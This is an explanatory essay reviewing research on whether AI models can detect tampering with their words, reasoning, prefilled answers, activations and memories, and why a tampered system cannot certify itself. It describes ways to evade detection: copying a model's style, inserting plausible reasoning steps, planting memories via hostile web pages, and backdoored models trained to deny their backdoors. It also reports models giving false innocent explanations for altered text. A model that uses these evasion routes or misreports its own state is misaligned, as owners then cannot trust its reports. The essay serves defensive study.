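Hashes, probes and scanners all examine an AI from outside. It would be more convenient if the AI could tell its owner that someone had changed its memories or reasoning. Suppose an intruder secretly replaces words in a letter while Marta's assistant is writing it. The change may disturb the model and make the rest of the letter worse, the model may remark that a word looks out of place, or it may correctly report that somebody has interfered with its text. A model can show one of these responses without the others. A correct report would help Marta most, but models rarely give one unless asked.

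### Replacing a word as the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured all three reactions in 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 100 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever it wrote "the", a program replaced the word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each question had 101 substitutes, so each model went through 10,100 trials.

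To measure disturbance, Cetoli used surprisal:

*s* = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, and surprisal is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.3 has 1.20, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 0.51 nats. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement. In all 19 models, this average was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer to the same question.

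This rise doesn't show that a model has detected anything, since a sentence with "scarf" in place of "the" is harder to continue. Part of the rise may instead come from the comparison Cetoli used. The word after "the" is often a noun that is hard to predict, but Cetoli compared these tokens with the average for the whole untouched answer, not with the same point in it.

Three of the tested models also judged all the replies, including their own, by majority vote. The table shows five of the 19 models. One reply can count in several columns.

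| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Remarked on the odd word | Became incoherent or fixated on it | Still gave the right answer | Stated that a word had been replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 82% | 32% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.10 | 9% | 66% | 47% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.0% |

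The replacement disrupted gpt-oss-20B the most, but Qwen2.5-14B remarked on the odd word far more often. Larger models were not clearly better. Across all 19 models, fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been replaced, and Qwen2.5-14B wrote most of those. In one of them, it wrongly placed the replacement in the user's question.

Models that commented on the odd word usually invented an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been "trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!", and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo by the user.

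These explanations are false but understandable. Typing errors are common, and nobody had told the models that a program might edit their answers. The program also keeps replacing "the" in the model's explanation, which makes the tampering hard to describe. For example, one model wrote that "lantern is replaced with lantern". The 0.1% therefore measures what models report without being asked, under difficult conditions. They might do better if someone warned them and then asked.

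### Editing a model's reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned models that their reasoning might be altered and asked them whether it had been. They tested four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They altered the reasoning in half of the cases, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

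The changes were drastic, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or replacing all of it with another model's reasoning about the same problem. The researchers also tried inserting one irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy was mostly only slightly above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. The models did no better when they had to judge the first half of their reasoning while still working on the rest. In early tests without a warning, they performed at chance, so the researchers dropped that condition.

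Accuracy tended to be highest on a set of mathematics competition problems, but that set had only 30 problems. With so few, a model that guessed could easily score between 32% and 68%. The other two sets had about 200 problems each, which narrows that range to 43–57%.

Napa and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by a different model. If a model could recognize its own way of reasoning, it should find changes to its own text more easily than changes to another model's. None of the four models showed a significant difference on the main set of problems. This suggests that when they do detect a change, they do so by spotting something that doesn't fit, as any careful reader might.

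The models' attempts to locate the change support this. The researchers told the models that someone had altered one step, explained how, and asked which one. The models found the irrelevant sentence about the rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. An attacker who wants to mislead a model would instead insert a sentence that concerns the problem but doesn't follow from the previous step. When the researchers did this, accuracy at detecting the change fell below chance.

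The study didn't include the best closed models, because their providers don't let customers supply the model's reasoning. Napa and colleagues suspect those models would do better.

### Answers the model did not write

Developers of some closed models let customers write part of the model's visible answer, which is called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefilling to test whether models can recognise when someone else has written part of their answer. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, whose safety tests rely on prefilling.

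Researchers asked each model to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which its preference was stable across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, as if the model had written it. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were. The rate was highest when the inserted text looked like the model's reasoning and lowest when the researchers invented a complete earlier answer. The model never mistook its own text for an insertion.

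The model often went back to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. With invented earlier answers, this happened in 28% of cases. Combining the published figures gives roughly the following picture for those cases:

| | Returned to its usual preference | Went along with the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the insertion | 5% | 4% |
| Did not recognise it | 28% | 63% |

A model that still prefers independent games can say so without detecting that someone forged its previous answer. This protects the user from one bad answer, but the user doesn't learn about the tampering.

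Recognition of tampering depended largely on style. The Claude models more often identified altered reasoning as not their own after a different model had rephrased it, and recognition fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own writing. An attacker with samples of a model's writing could exploit this by copying its style. In one test with longer records of agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added.

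Some of the most impressive results lack a proper comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of the records showing it taking seriously harmful actions were not its own, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine records of that kind, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly reject them. That rate matters because the newer Claude Opus 4.6 rejected nearly all the programming work it was shown, including most of its own successful work.

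Stronger prompting helped models recognise insertions, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught up to 95% of those that looked like reasoning. However, warning models in advance also increased false alarms. When simply asked to continue an altered conversation, models almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also found that models' ability to notice such changes was inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

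### Injecting a concept into the activations

A model might instead detect a change to its activations, or internal numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic on several Claude models. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result, *v*, to the activations *h* at one layer while the model handled an unrelated request:

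*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own answer. At low strengths it tended to miss the injection, and at high strengths its answers became confused or incoherent.

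None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare, although a true rate of 3% would produce none in about one such test in 20. The models needed the explanation to do well. When Lindsey only asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

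Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on tampering:

1. The model reads a sentence that has nothing to do with bread, and the user asks what word comes to mind.
2. Lindsey writes "bread" as the model's answer.
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that. It usually replies that the word was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeats the test, but also adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence. The model now often says that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason.

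Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forged answer, didn't have this effect. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier activations to judge whether an answer was its own. These activations are therefore evidence of who wrote the word, and anyone who can change them can forge that evidence along with the text. Few attackers have such access, although attacks on a running model's cache aim at something similar.

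### The tendency to answer yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. At first the model seemed to detect strong injections with up to 97% accuracy, after correction for its usual preference for "no". The researchers then asked questions to which the answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 24 for the question about the injection and by about 25 for the one about breathing underwater, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes".

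The same model did much better on questions where a general shift towards "yes" wouldn't help. It could tell which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy (10% by chance), and which of two injections was stronger with up to 83% accuracy (50% by chance). Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. The model clearly had information about the injection, even though its yes-or-no answers were useless.

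Other models don't seem to have such a strong bias. Lindsey put similar control questions to Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports detection rates of up to 53.9% in a Qwen model and 31.7% in a Llama model, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. It found little evidence of a general bias towards "yes" in the Qwen model, which it examined most closely. The models only sometimes named the right concept.

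*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation of how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Some internal features promote "no" as the default answer. An injection activates other features that suppress these, which allows the model to answer "yes". Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In a second model, whose training stages are public, the ability appeared after the developer trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

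Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and this may make them deny detecting anything. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore be able to report more accurately than they normally do.

### Something odd or someone interfering

Even when a model correctly reports tampering, it may have detected only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual only when he had interfered with it, so the model could do well without distinguishing interference from anything else unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this distinction by adding trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models frequently reported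 an injection in these trials too, even though their instructions explained the difference.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. They also argue that success at this task would not prove that a model monitors its own states, because a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the activations are unusually large could detect injections just as reliably. That objection matters less for security, since an owner can use an alarm whatever mechanism produces it. But the owner does need to know whether an intruder caused it or just a strange email.

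Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar limit in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from the numbers left in its cache.

When they simply asked, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but to only 0.8% without one. In another version, they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights. It then reported fine-tuning about as often as it had reported injections, which suggests that it can't tell the two apart.

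Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also estimated what the model would have answered at each layer. In injection trials, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end but dropped sharply in the last two or three. Someone who probes the model's internal layers might therefore learn more than someone who only asks the model.

No wording worked for every model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance, when it was given the document that had helped Qwen. An owner who wanted to question an AI about tampering would first have to test the wording on that model, with both genuine and altered cases.

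### Planted memories

None of these experiments planted an entry in a lasting memory store and asked an agent whether it was genuine. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues invented an earlier answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only about 9% of the forgeries. A forged memory in such a store would probably be harder to recognise. In Lindsey's test with "bread", the model could use activations from earlier in the same conversation, but a note from last week usually survives only as text, so the agent would have to judge it by its style and content.

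In many attacks on memory, the agent itself writes the false entry after reading a hostile web page. Recognising its own writing wouldn't help the agent detect the tampering, because the false content came from the web page, and only a record of the source would show that.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests with agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes openly refused to follow a planted memory, which is some indirect evidence that models can notice tampering. But a model can refuse because an action looks harmful, without suspecting that someone planted the memory. A false memory that recommends a particular brand doesn't give the model that reason to refuse.

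The studies also cover a limited range of models. Cetoli tested only models small enough to fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor, and Lindsey's tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues covered some later closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but developers have since released newer ones.

### Whether a tampered system can certify itself

Better detection would still leave a more basic problem, because the tampering may also have affected the part of the AI that answers the question. The argument goes as follows:

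1. An AI that certifies itself has to use its own weights, harness and memories both to examine itself and to write the answer.
2. Someone who has changed these parts may also have changed how the AI examines itself or what it reports.
3. A tampered AI can therefore give the same reassuring answer as an intact one.
4. If the owner has nothing but the answer, the owner can't tell which of the two gave it.

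Thompson's compiler is an older example of the same difficulty, since reading its source code did not reveal that it had been altered. An attacker could also train a backdoored AI model to output denials that it has a backdoor. Lindsey's "bread" experiment shows, on a small scale, that changing the evidence a model uses can change its conclusion.

The value of a reassuring answer depends on how much more often intact systems give it than tampered ones:

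odds after the answer = odds before × P(reassuring, if tampered) / P(reassuring, if intact)

If tampered and intact AIs both always give a reassuring answer, the owner learns nothing from it. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has forged an earlier answer, and the AI recognises forgeries as often as Claude Opus 4.5 did. It would give a reassuring answer in 91% of tampered cases and all intact ones, so that answer would lower the owner's estimate only from 10% to 9.2%. If the AI recognised 95% of forgeries without false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%. However, no one in these experiments was trying to make the model lie about the tampering, as a real attacker might.

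If intact systems rarely report tampering, an AI's report that it has been tampered with is stronger evidence than its report that it hasn't. The owner should still investigate before acting, because an attacker could plant text that makes an AI report tampering, perhaps to get the owner to delete genuine memories.

Most tampering is partial, so an AI's self-checks can still be useful. An outsider who has planted a false bank account number in the memory of Marta's assistant has usually left the weights and the harness alone, so the assistant can compare the number with old invoices and tell her that they disagree. But it can't certify its own integrity, because it can't establish from the inside how far the tampering went. The false entry may also be in its context while it checks, perhaps with a note that someone has already confirmed the number.

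Marta could also check the assistant's answer by giving the same invoice to a second assistant that has no access to the first one's memory. A different account number would expose the problem. But two copies of a model with the same backdoor may give the same wrong answer, just as two builds with the same tampered compiler produce the same bad package. The second assistant therefore has to differ from the first in whatever part the attacker may have changed, and Marta or a program outside both assistants has to compare the answers.

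A third reply is to use reference values from outside, such as the developer's published hash of the weights. If the assistant compares the file with the hash, Marta still has to trust it to report the result honestly. She can avoid this by running the check with a separate, trusted program, or by using hardware attestation if the model runs on someone else's server.

Even if the argument is correct, a trusted outside check avoids the problem because the system no longer certifies itself. This works well for weights and code. For a memory store, the nearest equivalent is a protected log of writes and their sources, but the log can't show that the sources told the truth.
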